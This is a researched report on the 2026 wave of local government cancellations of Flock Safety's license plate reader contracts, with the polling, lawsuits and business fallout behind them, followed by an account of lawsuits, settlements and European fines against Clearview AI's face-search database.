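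The council in Cumberland, Rhode Island, voted 6–1 in October 2026 to end its contract after a lawsuit over a false arrest involving the town's plate readers. In Farmington, Arkansas, the police recommended cancelling after a false hit and after finding cameras pointed at private property.

### Camera maps and search logs

Residents can't object to a camera they haven't noticed. Will Freeman, an activist in Colorado, runs DeFlock.me, where volunteers had mapped more than 76,000 plate readers by February 2026. *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, used camera locations from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-built map, and put the number of Flock cameras above 100,000, not far short of the company's own figure. Langley called the DeFlock project "terroristic" in a September 2025 interview with Forbes. Freeman replied that it had only made a website mapping the cameras.

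Local campaigns also organized around maps of the cameras. In Crystal, Minnesota, Brady O'Rourke walked to a busy street a few times a week and blocked a camera's view with a sign taped to a long-handled roof rake. The sign advertised a local DeFlock website (Anderson, 2026, *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*). In September the Crystal police announced that they would end their involvement with Flock entirely, citing residents' privacy concerns. In Harrisonburg, Virginia, the city council voted unanimously to cancel after a group called DeFlock Harrisonburg spoke. DeFlock The USA, a separate activist site that published *When Voters Get a Say, Surveillance Tech Loses* (2026), offers a camera map, a list of upcoming meetings and a tracker of cancellations. State affiliates of the ACLU, the civil liberties group, helped residents organize and lobbied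 cities to cancel.

Flock's audit logs record which agency ran each search and the purpose it gave. Because local governments hold these logs, residents can request them under public records laws. Sam Aly, a resident of Pflugerville, Texas, did so in 2026 and found that hundreds of outside agencies had been searching the city's data. Petrovich (2026) reported in *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* that the city manager had staff cover the lenses and shut the system down before the council voted unanimously on August 25 to cancel. The small town of Bridgewater, Virginia, stopped using Flock after journalists revealed millions of searches of its data.

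One officer's national query runs against every participating camera at once, so a single search can appear in the records of thousands of towns. Most of those 1.6 million searches probably had nothing to do with Pflugerville, but the total still shows that the city had little practical control over who searched its records, which was what mattered to the council. Flock's search log, which the company offers as a safeguard, became its opponents' best source of evidence.

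### How cancellations spread between towns

Most of these governments left early instead of waiting for a renewal date. Only 70 of the 284 entries are nonrenewals, including those in which a council removed the money from a budget. At least some of the contracts made leaving early easy. Midland, Texas, gave Flock 60 days' notice and Manvel, Texas, gave 30. Free trials and pilots were even easier to end. The sheriff of Oceana County, Michigan, stopped a 90-day trial after one week.

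Contracts that came up for renewal often continued automatically unless officials acted, which put opponents at a disadvantage. Tompkins County, New York, voted 12–1 to cancel before its contract renewed automatically, and Cohasset, Massachusetts, also acted before an automatic renewal. Annual budgets gave opponents a more reliable opportunity, since a council has to vote on them. The board of Dane County, Wisconsin, voted 32–1 to remove the Flock money from its budget.

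Cancellations also clustered among neighboring communities. In December 2025 Springfield, Oregon, cancelled after revelations in neighboring Eugene. In September 2026 five Wisconsin law enforcement agencies around Fond du Lac jointly announced they were leaving because they had learned of out-of-state sharing. On August 26 Tempe, which leans Democratic, switched off its cameras, and three hours later the Republican-leaning town of Cave Creek did the same. Cave Creek's officials cited misuse elsewhere and the theft of one of their cameras, and said they couldn't guarantee residents' privacy once data left town. Neighbors may have been copying one another or reacting to the same news, and the timing alone doesn't show which.

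Cancellations can also encourage others by making the shared network less useful. Suppose ten neighboring towns each pay for 20 cameras and share them, so police in each town can search 200. If five towns leave, police in the others can search only 100, but their towns pay the same. Most drivers stay near home, so losing a neighboring town's cameras matters far more to a detective than losing those of a town a thousand miles away. A handful of cancellations in one area can therefore make the network less useful to police there even when it has barely shrunk nationally. Towns that stay but restrict sharing, as Flagstaff first did, have the same effect on other towns.

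In October 2026, Richmond's mayor announced that the city would not renew its Flock contract, calling the tool "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. Neighboring Henrico County voted that month to end its own contract early. The mayor's remark is a single piece of evidence, and a mayor under pressure might rather give a practical reason than concede to critics. The reasoning is still sound, because Flock grew partly by becoming more useful to existing customers as new ones joined, and cancellations reverse that effect.

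### Both parties, and two Republican governors

Opponents on the left and right disliked the cameras for different reasons. NPR's *Flock cameras draw opposition from across the political spectrum* (2026) reported that progressives objected to searches for immigrants and people seeking abortions, while conservatives warned of a national gun registry and government overreach. The two camps could vote for the same cancellation without agreeing on other issues, so a council member in a Republican town risked little by joining a cause that had started in liberal college towns.

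By late summer Flock had become an issue in the midterm elections. On August 26, the day Tempe and Cave Creek acted, Republican senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an investigation of what he called an "unprecedented national surveillance network," in a letter reproduced in *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026), from his office. Hours later Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a left-wing independent, promised legislation to stop the company. In Pennsylvania both candidates for governor supported a ban.

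In Wisconsin, for example, politicians moved quickly. In April Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor, said when asked about Flock cameras that he didn't know what they were. By early September he was promising to pause state funding for them. State Representative Calvin Callahan, who had sponsored a bill to provide grants for Flock cameras, announced plans for a hearing on their use.

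Some powerful people still defended the cameras. Mitchell Davis III, president of the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives, called the technology invaluable and said communities should set guidelines and punish misuse instead of removing the cameras. President Trump said "I like them," according to TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras*.

On August 27, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies to stop funding Flock cameras. Much of the state's money for the cameras had come from the Motor Vehicle Crime Prevention Authority, which had spent at least $30 million and helped agencies install at least 3,200 cameras since 2023, according to *Abbott blocks state agencies from spending money on Flock cameras* (Runnels, 2026). The authority drew on a $1 charge on auto insurance policies, which legislators had passed unanimously to fight catalytic converter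 theft. Lawmakers told the Texas Tribune, which was about to publish an investigation of the grants, that nobody had discussed plate readers before the vote.

Abbott's order paused only state spending. Cities could still pay for cameras themselves, and Abbott's spokesman said most outside funding came from the federal government. Even so, Plano disabled its cameras, Hewitt ended its contract because it lost the money, and the sheriff of Stephens County dropped plans to install any.

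Around the start of September, the Florida transportation department under Governor Ron DeSantis revoked permits for plate readers on state highway land, regardless of which company made them. Counties and cities could keep cameras on their own roads, but the busiest routes often belong to the state. Leon, Wakulla, Franklin and Liberty counties and the cities of Live Oak and Panama City all ended their contracts after the order.

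The state orders account for only 11 of the 284 cancellations, and they came after local governments had begun to cancel. By DeFlock's count, more than 90 cities had moved to cancel or reject Flock contracts by August 26, and Abbott said in a radio interview that some Texas cities and counties were already leaving. The governors followed local governments at least as much as they led them, though their orders also affected places where no council had taken up the question.

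### What the polls found

Public opinion appears to have turned within a year. A YouGov survey of 20,000 people found 46% opposed to Flock's cameras in their communities and 38% in favor, whereas a majority had been in favor the year before. YouGov gave the results to the Washington Post, and the figures here come from TechCrunch's summary, as quoted on Slashdot, which paraphrases the question. In an earlier survey, in September 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 8,832 adults whether their local government should share plate reader data with federal agencies "for the purpose of immigration enforcement." It found 45% opposed, nearly three-quarters of them strongly, and 40% in favor.

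Other surveys from 2026 found larger majorities against the cameras, partly because of how pollsters asked their questions. *What the Flock?* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, surveyed 1,000 registered voters from September 10 to 14. Opponents of police use outnumbered supporters by 23 points, with 17% unsure. Majorities in both parties were concerned. Supporters outnumbered opponents in only one partisan group, Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, by 46% to 40%. When asked to pick their top worries, a third of respondents chose the collection of information about people not suspected of any crime.

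In Wisconsin, 63% of registered voters in a Marquette poll called the cameras an unacceptable violation of privacy, and 37% called them an important tool for police investigations, according to Styf (2026), in *Poll*. The interviewers first told people that Flock had 120,000 cameras that let the company and police track vehicles, which probably raised the share who called them a privacy violation. The two answers add up to 100%, so the poll did not count people who thought both or neither. A national Marquette Law School Poll of 1,023 adults in early September also found that most people opposed the cameras.

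The National Policing Institute, a research group that works with police, surveyed 1,435 adults for *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*. It found that 54.4% opposed police use of the readers in their community, 34.6% favored it and 11% were undecided. Support depended heavily on the purpose. Using the readers to find missing or abducted children was acceptable to 88.3%, while 17.7% accepted using them to monitor protests. Hearing accurate arguments for one side or the other barely changed people's views, but 57.5% said their support would rise if their police adopted the safeguards they had chosen from a list. The most popular safeguard was an independent outside audit.

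Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* (2026) reported that nearly 60% of the same respondents favored keeping existing programs. Even if every supporter and every undecided person favored keeping them, at least one respondent in eight must have both opposed plate readers and wanted to keep the ones already in place. CivicScience similarly found that, among adults with an opinion, more supported requiring a case number for every search (52%) than cancelling contracts outright (43%).

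Councils that cancelled had usually heard from far fewer people. Commissioners in Davidson County, North Carolina, ended their contract after 14 people spoke against the cameras at a hearing, and the council in Wylie, Texas, received a petition from 700 residents. People who speak against cameras at a hearing tend to want them removed, while many of the NPI's respondents would have accepted an outside auditor. Barnstable, Massachusetts, tried new safeguards, but its council then voted 7–3 to cancel because they still "fell short." Flagstaff and Tempe had also tightened their data sharing, but police in both cities were still checking their own searches.

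## What the Flock cancellations changed and what they left in place

Flock lost a small share of its customers in the 284 cancellations on the Institute for Justice's list. Around the end of August 2026, the company said it was in more than 5,000 communities, according to TechSpot (2026), and 284 is 5.7% of 5,000. Yet on December 2 Flock announced that it was laying off 28% of its staff.

### What the backlash did to Flock's business

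The 5.7% is rough because the two counts measure different things. The institute counts governments, including 15 that cancelled before any camera went up. Flock also sells to homeowners' associations, shops and churches, and if its 5,000 communities include some of these, the share of governments that left is higher. The institute's list also omits cities that switched to another supplier, which Flock lost as customers but which still have plate readers. Each government counts once, whatever its size. Flock's 120,000 cameras average 24 per community, but San Diego, which cancelled in November and so isn't among the 284, had 500.

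Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, California, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021. Ninety of them did so in August 2026, four times as many as in July. The institute's list shows the same surge.

Flock replied that it was still growing. Courtney Terlecki, a spokesperson, said new city partnerships had outpaced nonrenewals by about ten to one so far in 2026. Outsiders can't check the ratio because Flock did not disclose how many customers it had signed, and the number of new cities it implies depends on what Flock counts as a nonrenewal. Secure Justice counted 165 cancellations in roughly the first eight months of the year. If all of them count, Flock would have signed some 1,650 new cities, a third of its customer base. If Flock meant only contracts that cities let lapse, which are about a quarter of the institute's entries, roughly 40 cancellations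 would count and the ratio would imply about 400 new cities. The claim also predates September, the month with the most cancellations on the institute's list.

Three months later, a notice to Georgia labor officials listed 391 permanent job cuts out of Flock's 1,409 employees, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026), an Associated Press story that linked the cuts to slower-than-expected growth. Flock had employed about 1,600 people before voluntary departures in October, according to Primack's *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (2026). The departures and layoffs together cut its staff by more than a third, to about 1,000. Its founders told the remaining staff that some of the year's difficulties were industry-wide and some were specific to Flock.

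The contracts Flock failed to win probably hurt it more than the ones it lost. Losing 6% of its customers would not normally make a company cut a third of its staff, even if those customers were larger than average. But investors had valued Flock at $8.4 billion in April, a price that depended on it gaining many more customers, and by August any police chief thinking of buying the cameras could see how much trouble they had caused other chiefs. Flock may also simply have hired too fast. The company hasn't released the sales figures that would settle the question.

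Flock Safety's *An Important Update on Our Team* presented the cuts as a refocus on drones, responsible plate reading and community safety. Drones are Flock's fastest-growing product line. Police departments use them, for instance, to reach emergency scenes before officers do. Flock also promised a new product within weeks to prevent misuse of its plate readers, without explaining how it would work.

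Earlier in the backlash, Flock had cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven and changed its terms of use to forbid customers from using the service to stalk or harass anyone. But customers can choose a different storage period. Until March 2026, San Jose, California, kept its plate records for a year, although Flock's default was 30 days.

### Dropping the technology or only the vendor

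In Albany, a small city next to Berkeley, the Flock contract was due to expire on September 11, 2026, and the police had already looked for a replacement. The city asked for vendors with a record of transparency and public dashboards showing how officers used the data. It received six proposals and chose Motorola. The new contract would have cut the number of cameras from 34 to 24, most of them on the main roads in and out of town.

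Three days before the Flock contract ran out, the council rejected a Motorola contract, with four members opposed and the vice mayor abstaining. Aleksey (2026) reported in *Flock is out* that most public speakers wanted no plate readers at all. John Miki, a council member who wanted police to have the right tools, voted no because residents distrusted the companies that gather the data and feared others would misuse it. Another member, Robin López, said an agency using Flock had once wrongly run his plate as stolen.

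The council in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, declined to renew Flock for 2027 but gave the police 120 days to find a supplier offering more control over who sees the data. "Our city is not against the technology," Mayor Julia Arata-Fratta said in *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*, an article for a network of mayors. If the police find a supplier, this will be displacement, with another company replacing Flock, though fewer agencies may be able to search the new database.

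Fitchburg objected to Flock's national network, a complaint another company could answer by offering tighter controls. But Albany's critics objected to anyone keeping searchable records of where thousands of ordinary people drive, which is what every plate reader company sells. A campaign built on Flock's conduct can therefore win its vote and still leave the city with another company's cameras. In Santa Cruz, California, council members who wanted to leave Flock had at first urged the city to explore other vendors, Lookout Santa Cruz reported. At the January meeting, council member Brunner moved to keep Flock and share data only with neighboring counties that had similar values. Nobody seconded the motion, according to Santa Cruz Local's *Santa Cruz leaders vote to terminate contract with Flock* (2026).

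Other cities heard much the same complaints and kept Flock. In Dunwoody, Georgia, which has used the cameras since 2019, the council twice put off renewal over security, privacy and Flock employees' access to private cameras. It approved the contract after negotiating more safeguards. Mayor Lynn Deutsch cited retail crime, saying that 85% of the city's crime is in its commercial core and blaming shoplifting for store closings and hundreds of lost jobs. *Dallas City Council rejects proposal to end Flock camera funding* (Brown, 2026) reported that a proposal to end funding for 300 Flock cameras failed on September 2. Dallas kept the cameras despite local protest and Governor Abbott's decision six days earlier to cut off state money for them.

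San Jose kept its cameras but limited what police could do with them. On March 10, 2026, its council unanimously approved changes proposed by the police chief. KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026) contrasted the decision with that of nearby Mountain View, which had cancelled two weeks earlier. The new rules cut data storage from a year to 30 days and barred cameras near abortion clinics, places of worship and consulates, according to CAIR, a Muslim civil rights group whose California branch was suing the city. Agencies asking for data also had to document their requests more fully. The shorter storage period probably matters most, because it removes eleven months of past movements from every search.

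### What police say they lose

Tamrat reported that San Diego police credited plate readers with helping in more than 600 investigations, leading to over 420 arrests and the recovery of at least 20 guns and $5.8 million in stolen property. Sean Elo-Rivera, a council member who voted against the cameras, said he would not deny their effectiveness "if you are watching everyone, all the time." Albany's police chief, Greg Galliano, cited their use in hit-and-run and commercial burglary cases. Paris Lewbel, a Flock spokesperson, said that when a city removes a tool that helps solve violent crimes, public safety "moves backwards."

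These numbers show that officers used the system often and found it useful, but not how many of the 420 arrests police would have made anyway, using a witness, a shop's own video or a fingerprint. A department that searches the plate database in every case involving a car will find that the database "assisted" in nearly every such case it solves.

To find out what the cameras add, researchers have to compare places or periods with and without them and measure two possible benefits separately. Plate readers might deter crime, which would reduce the number of offenses. Or they might help police solve crimes, which would raise the clearance rate (the share of reported crimes that police close, usually with an arrest). Cameras could well help solve crimes without deterring them, since most thieves may not know or care where the readers are.

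Flock says a new study shows that its cameras reduce crime. The Institute for Justice disputed this in its newsletter, *Cellphones searches, home searches, and strip searches*, in September, saying it saw no statistically significant effect in the same study. That means the difference was small enough that chance could have produced it. The cameras could still have a modest effect, since a study with too few places or too much ordinary variation in crime can miss one. Both organizations have a stake in the question, as Flock sells the cameras and the institute is suing two cities over them. The dispute is about deterrence, so it doesn't settle whether the cameras help police catch people, which is the claim police make most often.

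The cancellations could provide a better test. More than 170 governments cancelled in August and September, at different times and often for reasons unrelated to local crime. Researchers could compare their clearance rates for car thefts and hit-and-runs over the next year with those of similar towns that kept their cameras. The comparison would probably understate the cameras' effect, because a detective in a town without them can still ask a colleague in the next town to run a search. Until someone does this work, councils are weighing privacy harms they can describe against a public safety benefit that nobody has measured well.

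### What a council vote can't reach

A council can end only its own contracts. Sheriffs and campus police sign their own, and Flock Safety also markets plate readers to homeowners' associations, apartment complexes, grocery stores, hospitals and places of worship. Mountain View shut down its 30 cameras, but its residents still drive past cameras in San Jose, which is in the same county and has nearly 500.

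The University of Georgia's police department, which no city council supervises, found in an internal investigation that an IT employee had run 85 unauthorized Flock searches. Some were about a hit-and-run involving his wife. He had administrative access to the system but no authority to investigate, ABC News reported.

A city also cannot take back data that outside agencies have already seen. Mountain View's police chief disclosed in January 2026 that unauthorized agencies had been searching the city's license plate data for more than a year, according to San José Spotlight. The program's rules prohibited out-of-state sharing and use for immigration enforcement, but an audit found that the system had not enforced them. Cancelling stopped new searches, but any outside agency that saved a result in a case file still has it.

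Cities that decline to renew, as Richmond and Fitchburg did, have to wait for the contract to run out. Even then, the cameras may stay on their poles. When Albany's council voted, it was unclear what would happen to the city's 34 cameras after the Flock contract expired that Friday. In Lincoln Park, Michigan, the council had the cameras covered with black plastic bags in October while it decided what to do, a temporary measure that officials could reverse in an afternoon.

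### San Diego, which shut its cameras off twice

San Diego has been through the whole cycle twice in ten years. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors. The Sustainability Department pitched the project as a way to tell residents about traffic and parking, and it did not include policing. *The Flock fight was not a one-off. San Diego has long battled surveillance* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article, describes this history. PANA, an immigrant rights group that campaigned against the cameras, reposted the article on its site.

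The police took well over a year to realize that about 3,000 streetlights contained cameras. In 2018 they began using the footage, notably after a fatal shooting at a fried chicken restaurant. The cameras also recorded a sheriff's deputy shooting a fleeing man, and the footage later helped convict the deputy. But residents had never agreed to police cameras, and privacy groups, civil rights groups and technology experts joined to oppose them. By late summer 2020 the whole system had been shut off.

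Three years later the police had cameras on streetlights again. In September 2023 the city signed a no-bid contract with Ubicquia for 500 cameras equipped with Flock's plate-reading software. By then San Diego also had the TRUST Ordinance, under which the city council reviews each police surveillance tool every year and can withdraw its authorization.

San Diego's first reviews ended in the police's favor. In November 2025 the city's Privacy Advisory Board, in its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), urged the council to stop using plate readers until the police had fixed their annual report, and said that both Flock and the police were violating the ordinance. A week later, Tamrat reported, a council committee voted unanimously to disregard the advice. In December the full council approved the plate reader policy 5–3, over the objections of a crowded gallery, according to Times of San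 Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025).

Even then, council leaders were uneasy about the supplier. In *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*, a December 10 memo, LaCava and Lee (2025) asked the police to invite information from other plate reader vendors, citing changes at the federal level and concerns about Flock in particular. If the city had acted on the memo, San Diego might have ended up where Fitchburg is heading. That same month, the police signed a contract for another Flock product, a software platform called Nova, without bringing it to the oversight process. They said it was exempt. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) made the deal public in April. An annual review can remove only the tools submitted to it, so a department that decides for itself what counts as surveillance technology can keep some tools from being reviewed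 by the council.

By October the national wave of opposition to Flock had reached San Diego. McWhinney (2026) reported in *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract* that council member Stephen Whitburn withdrew his support for Flock and that the budget committee voted unanimously on October 21 to end the city's use of the system. Bowen (2026) noted in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* that the proposal still needed the full council's approval and that Mayor Todd Gloria could veto it.

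Then it emerged that the police had used the plate readers in an internal affairs investigation to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. The department said it had used the readers in six investigations of employees and that its rules allowed this. If so, an audit for rule violations would not have flagged these searches. Two more council members, Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, withdrew their support, which gave opponents enough votes to override a veto. The council president moved the annual review forward from December, and the mayor said he would not use his veto.

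On November 16, after hours of nearly unanimous public opposition, the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end authorization for the plate readers. It also voted 5–2 to end the streetlight cameras, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). By noon the next day, only two administrators handling the shutdown still had access. That Friday, Flock confirmed it had disconnected its services. The city is having the remaining data deleted, except what police had already saved as evidence, and Ubicquia is to remove the cameras for free. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off a network of fixed plate readers.

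This cancellation offers some of the best evidence that pressure worked. Whitburn, Campillo and von Wilpert all voted for the cameras in the 2025 review, then reversed themselves less than a year later. Two of them changed position only after the tracking story broke, though, so the campaign alone might not have been enough. The campaign had kept the cameras controversial long enough for the scandal to matter, and the ordinance gave the council a ready occasion to vote. Campillo left open restoring his support, saying he was withdrawing it until the department showed it had safeguards against further misuse.

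Dozens of other police surveillance tools were reauthorized at the same meeting. This reversal may not last, since the 2020 streetlight shutdown was also a reversal and lasted three years.

### The Norfolk and San Jose lawsuits

Where councils keep the cameras, residents who oppose them have filed civil suits against a city's whole program, whereas the cases in Oklahoma and Alabama were criminal. A win could require police to get a warrant for every database search.

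In Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice represents two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington. Norfolk's cameras photographed Schmidt's car 475 times in four and a half months and Arrington's 325 times, according to the local public broadcaster WHRO (2026). Schmidt's car was photographed about three and a half times a day, more than in the Tulsa case but far less than the 101 location points a day in *Carpenter*. The federal government filed a statement supporting the city. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), a federal judge heard argument on January 14 and later ruled for Norfolk without a trial. The judge found that the city's cameras don't capture the whole of anyone's movements, according to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026). On the question of when such a system would go too far, the judge wrote that, "at least in Norfolk, Virginia,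 the answer is: not today," which left open a different answer in the future.

The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four other states. Soyfer and Frommer (2026) filed the drivers' *Opening Brief of Appellants* on April 13. A week later the Policing Project, a center that works on police accountability, filed a brief supporting them, arguing that the system's reach makes using it a search. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie* decision, issued in June after both briefs, gives the drivers a stronger precedent than was available when the trial judge ruled in January. The appeals court appears not to have ruled by early December.

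San Jose faces two suits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the ACLU of Northern California filed the first in state court in November 2025 on behalf of two nonprofits that serve residents, CAIR's California branch and SIREN. They argued that searching the plate database without a warrant violates California's constitution. Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj tentatively ruled for the city in August, and KTVU's *Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit* quoted an EFF lawyer's objection that he had wrongly likened the network to simple surveillance cameras. He dismissed the case on October 2. Menconi (2026), in *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*, reported that he had followed an earlier California appeals court decision that drivers can't expect privacy on public streets. Nishar and Crocker (2026), in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing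 Ruling*, said the EFF would appeal and complained that the judge had ignored the importance of the Supreme Court's rulings on location data collected over time. The dismissal came one day after Judge Hill ruled the other way in Oklahoma.

The second San Jose suit is still pending in federal court. The Institute for Justice's *Three San Jose Residents File Federal Class Action Lawsuit* (2026) announced it on April 15, 2026, and put the number of city cameras at 474. The suit relies on the Fourth Amendment, so the state judge's reading of California's constitution doesn't decide it. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Tan v. City of San Jose* describes the proposed class as every San Jose resident who was driving when the city's cameras photographed a vehicle after April 15, 2025.

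Like the criminal cases, the suits against San Jose and Norfolk may depend on how complete a record the cameras make, and the backlash has made that record less complete. San Jose has shortened its storage period, and elsewhere in Virginia, Richmond and Henrico County are leaving Flock. These changes protect drivers right away, but also make it easier for a city that keeps its cameras to argue, as Norfolk did successfully, that its records don't show all of a driver's movements.

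## What lawsuits, fines and public anger did to Clearview AI

Drivers who disliked Flock's cameras could complain to the council that had signed the contract, but people whose faces Clearview AI collected from the web have no council to complain to. They are not customers, so they have no subscription to cancel, and most will never know whether an officer has searched for them.

Clearview has faced more kinds of pressure than Ring or Flock. Newspapers exposed it, websites told it to stop, European regulators fined it about €100 million, and lawyers sued it in several countries. It lost its private customers in the United States but kept its government customers, and its largest known federal order came in September 2025.

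### A search engine for faces

In the federal appeals ruling *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, Judge Hamilton (2026) explained how the product works. Clearview copies pictures from public web pages, including social media, and computes a template of each face. A customer uploads a photograph of an unknown person and gets back other photographs of that person, with links to the source pages, which may reveal the person's name, friends, politics or religion.

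The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Adapted Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes how the department uses Clearview AI to look for missing people, crime victims and suspects. Police at the Bureau of Indian Affairs upload a picture without a name and receive links to similar faces. They have to check any lead against other records before acting on it, and they copy what they need into their case files by hand.

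Clearview's database has grown quickly. In September 2025, paperwork for an ICE contract put it at more than 50 billion images, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which catalogs federal immigration policies. By February 2026, Clearview was advertising more than 60 billion.

Deleting a social media account doesn't remove the photos Clearview has already copied, and many people appear in pictures that someone else posted. Illinois residents can ask Clearview to block them from search results, but they must send the company a photograph of themselves so it knows whom to block. Clearview has extended the opt-out to other states, including California and Virginia, where new privacy laws required it. Hamilton noted that Clearview stopped doing business in some states instead.

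### The exposure and the platforms' demands

In *Take It at Face Value*, Wainer traces Clearview's legal troubles to a January 2020 New York Times article that introduced the company to the public. Clearview's customers then included private companies that wanted to identify people in security camera footage. One was the department store Macy's, which was later sued. Plaintiffs say Clearview also gave access to political allies, including members of Congress.

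Twitter, Google, Facebook and other platforms demanded that Clearview stop scraping their sites. They had more leverage than the people in the photographs, since they ran the sites and wrote the terms of use. But none of them appears to have sued, and Clearview kept collecting images. The Times had reported a database of about three billion images, and six years later the company advertised about 60 billion.

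Lawyers moved faster, filing the first federal class action within days of the article. Canada is the only country where Clearview is known to have given up a national police customer. The company had supplied the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal force, since 2019 and suspended service in July 2020. Lawyers filed a proposed class action in Canada that same month, while privacy regulators were also investigating. Biometric Update reported in 2025 that a Canadian appeals court had revived the class action.

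### The 2022 settlement in Illinois

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Illinois affiliate and four local groups sued Clearview in an Illinois state court on May 28, 2020, under BIPA, the consent law that keeps Ring's Familiar Faces out of the state. According to *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, an entry in DAIL, a university database of AI lawsuits, Clearview argued that Illinois could not regulate what it did elsewhere, that the First Amendment protected its work and that BIPA does not cover photographs. The judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2021.

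The two sides settled in May 2022, and the judge signed the consent order on May 11. The table lists the terms in the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*.

| What Clearview agreed to do | For how long | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Give no private business or individual access to its face database, paid or free, anywhere in the United States | Permanently, unless a change in the law would allow such access | Grant access where BIPA exempts it or people have given the consent BIPA requires |
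| Give no access to Illinois state and local agencies, or to private entities in Illinois | Five years, to May 11, 2027 | Serve federal agencies, even in Illinois, and state and local agencies elsewhere |
| Screen out photographs whose data place them in Illinois | Five years | Search Illinois residents' photographs that carry no location |
| Let Illinois residents opt out | No end date | Search for everyone who has not opted out |
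| Delete the face templates it made before it dropped private customers | Once other lawsuits no longer require it to keep them | Make new templates of the same faces under an exemption to BIPA |

Clearview also agreed to pay $250,000 in legal fees and $50,000 to advertise the opt-out, and admitted no wrongdoing. The permanent ban covers only the database. As CyberScoop noted, private companies could still buy other Clearview technology.

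The ACLU presented the private ban as proof that a strong state law can protect people across the country. That is fair, but the deletion clause achieved much less than it seems to. The plaintiffs acknowledged in the agreement that Clearview had already recreated the deleted templates or would do so, and that this would not be a breach.

### A class action settled for a share of the company

The class actions also sought money. A judicial panel moved eleven federal suits to Chicago. The plaintiffs there sued on behalf of everyone in the country whose face was in the database, with separate groups for residents of Illinois, California, New York and Virginia. The first settlement talks failed because Clearview could not afford a large payment. The mediator, a retired judge, said the company could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars.

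The lawyers then accepted a share of the company. If Clearview went public or someone bought it, the class would receive the value of a 23% stake. The court's settlement master could instead sell that stake or, through September 30, 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the judge's final approval. At Clearview's January 2024 valuation of $225 million, the stake was worth about $52 million. Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, called this new kind of deal a "future stakes settlement."

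A trial judge approved the class-action settlement on March 20, 2025. Critics objected that class members would earn more as Clearview sold more searches of their faces. A bipartisan group of states complained that nothing in the deal stopped Clearview from using the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). The states wanted at least a nationwide opt-out.

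On July 13, 2026, the appeals court threw out the approval, though it disagreed with both objections. Hamilton wrote that Clearview was unlikely to accept a settlement that gave up its business model, and that a trial might have used up the company's money before it paid anyone. The court faulted how the lawyers had divided the stake. Illinois residents would get ten shares each, residents of the other three states five, and everyone else one, but nobody had represented that last group. None of the eight original class representatives had agreed to the deal, and the lawyers had replaced them all. The two sides must now negotiate again or keep litigating. Nearly seven years after the first suit, class members have received nothing.

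### European fines that Clearview hasn't paid

European data protection law requires a legal basis for processing people's biometric data, even when their photographs are public. In December 2021 France's regulator ordered Clearview to stop this processing and delete its French data within two months. It fined the company €20 million in October 2022 for ignoring the order. In May 2023 it added €5.2 million because Clearview had sent no proof that it had complied, according to IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*. Italy's regulator fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

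Clearview has argued that these regulators have no power over it. When France fined it, its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said the company had no premises or clients there, according to Fortune (2024). Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable," according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. Clearview did not file an objection to the Dutch decision, so it can no longer appeal, but the fine is still hard to collect because the company has no known assets in the country.

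Regulators do not appear to have collected any of the fines. Solomon (2025), a Greek investigative outlet, found in April 2025 that Clearview had not paid them and apparently had not deleted European data. Italy was then still trying to notify the company formally. Three years after the fine, one of the Italian regulator's commissioners was working with the U.S. Federal Trade Commission to do so, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025).

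Britain's privacy regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year because the company served only foreign law enforcement, but the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. According to *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* by Privacy International, which had argued for this reading, the Upper Tribunal held that British data protection law binds Clearview because its processing relates to monitoring people's behavior, even if software does the monitoring. The ruling makes it harder for Clearview to claim that the law doesn't apply to it, but Britain would face the same difficulty in collecting a fine.

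Later that month noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its executives. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* explains that Austrian law allows prosecutors to pursue individuals for serious data protection violations, with penalties that can include prison. A company can ignore a foreign fine fairly easily, but an executive facing a criminal case might have to avoid traveling to Europe. Prosecutors have not publicly announced charges.

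### Federal agencies kept buying

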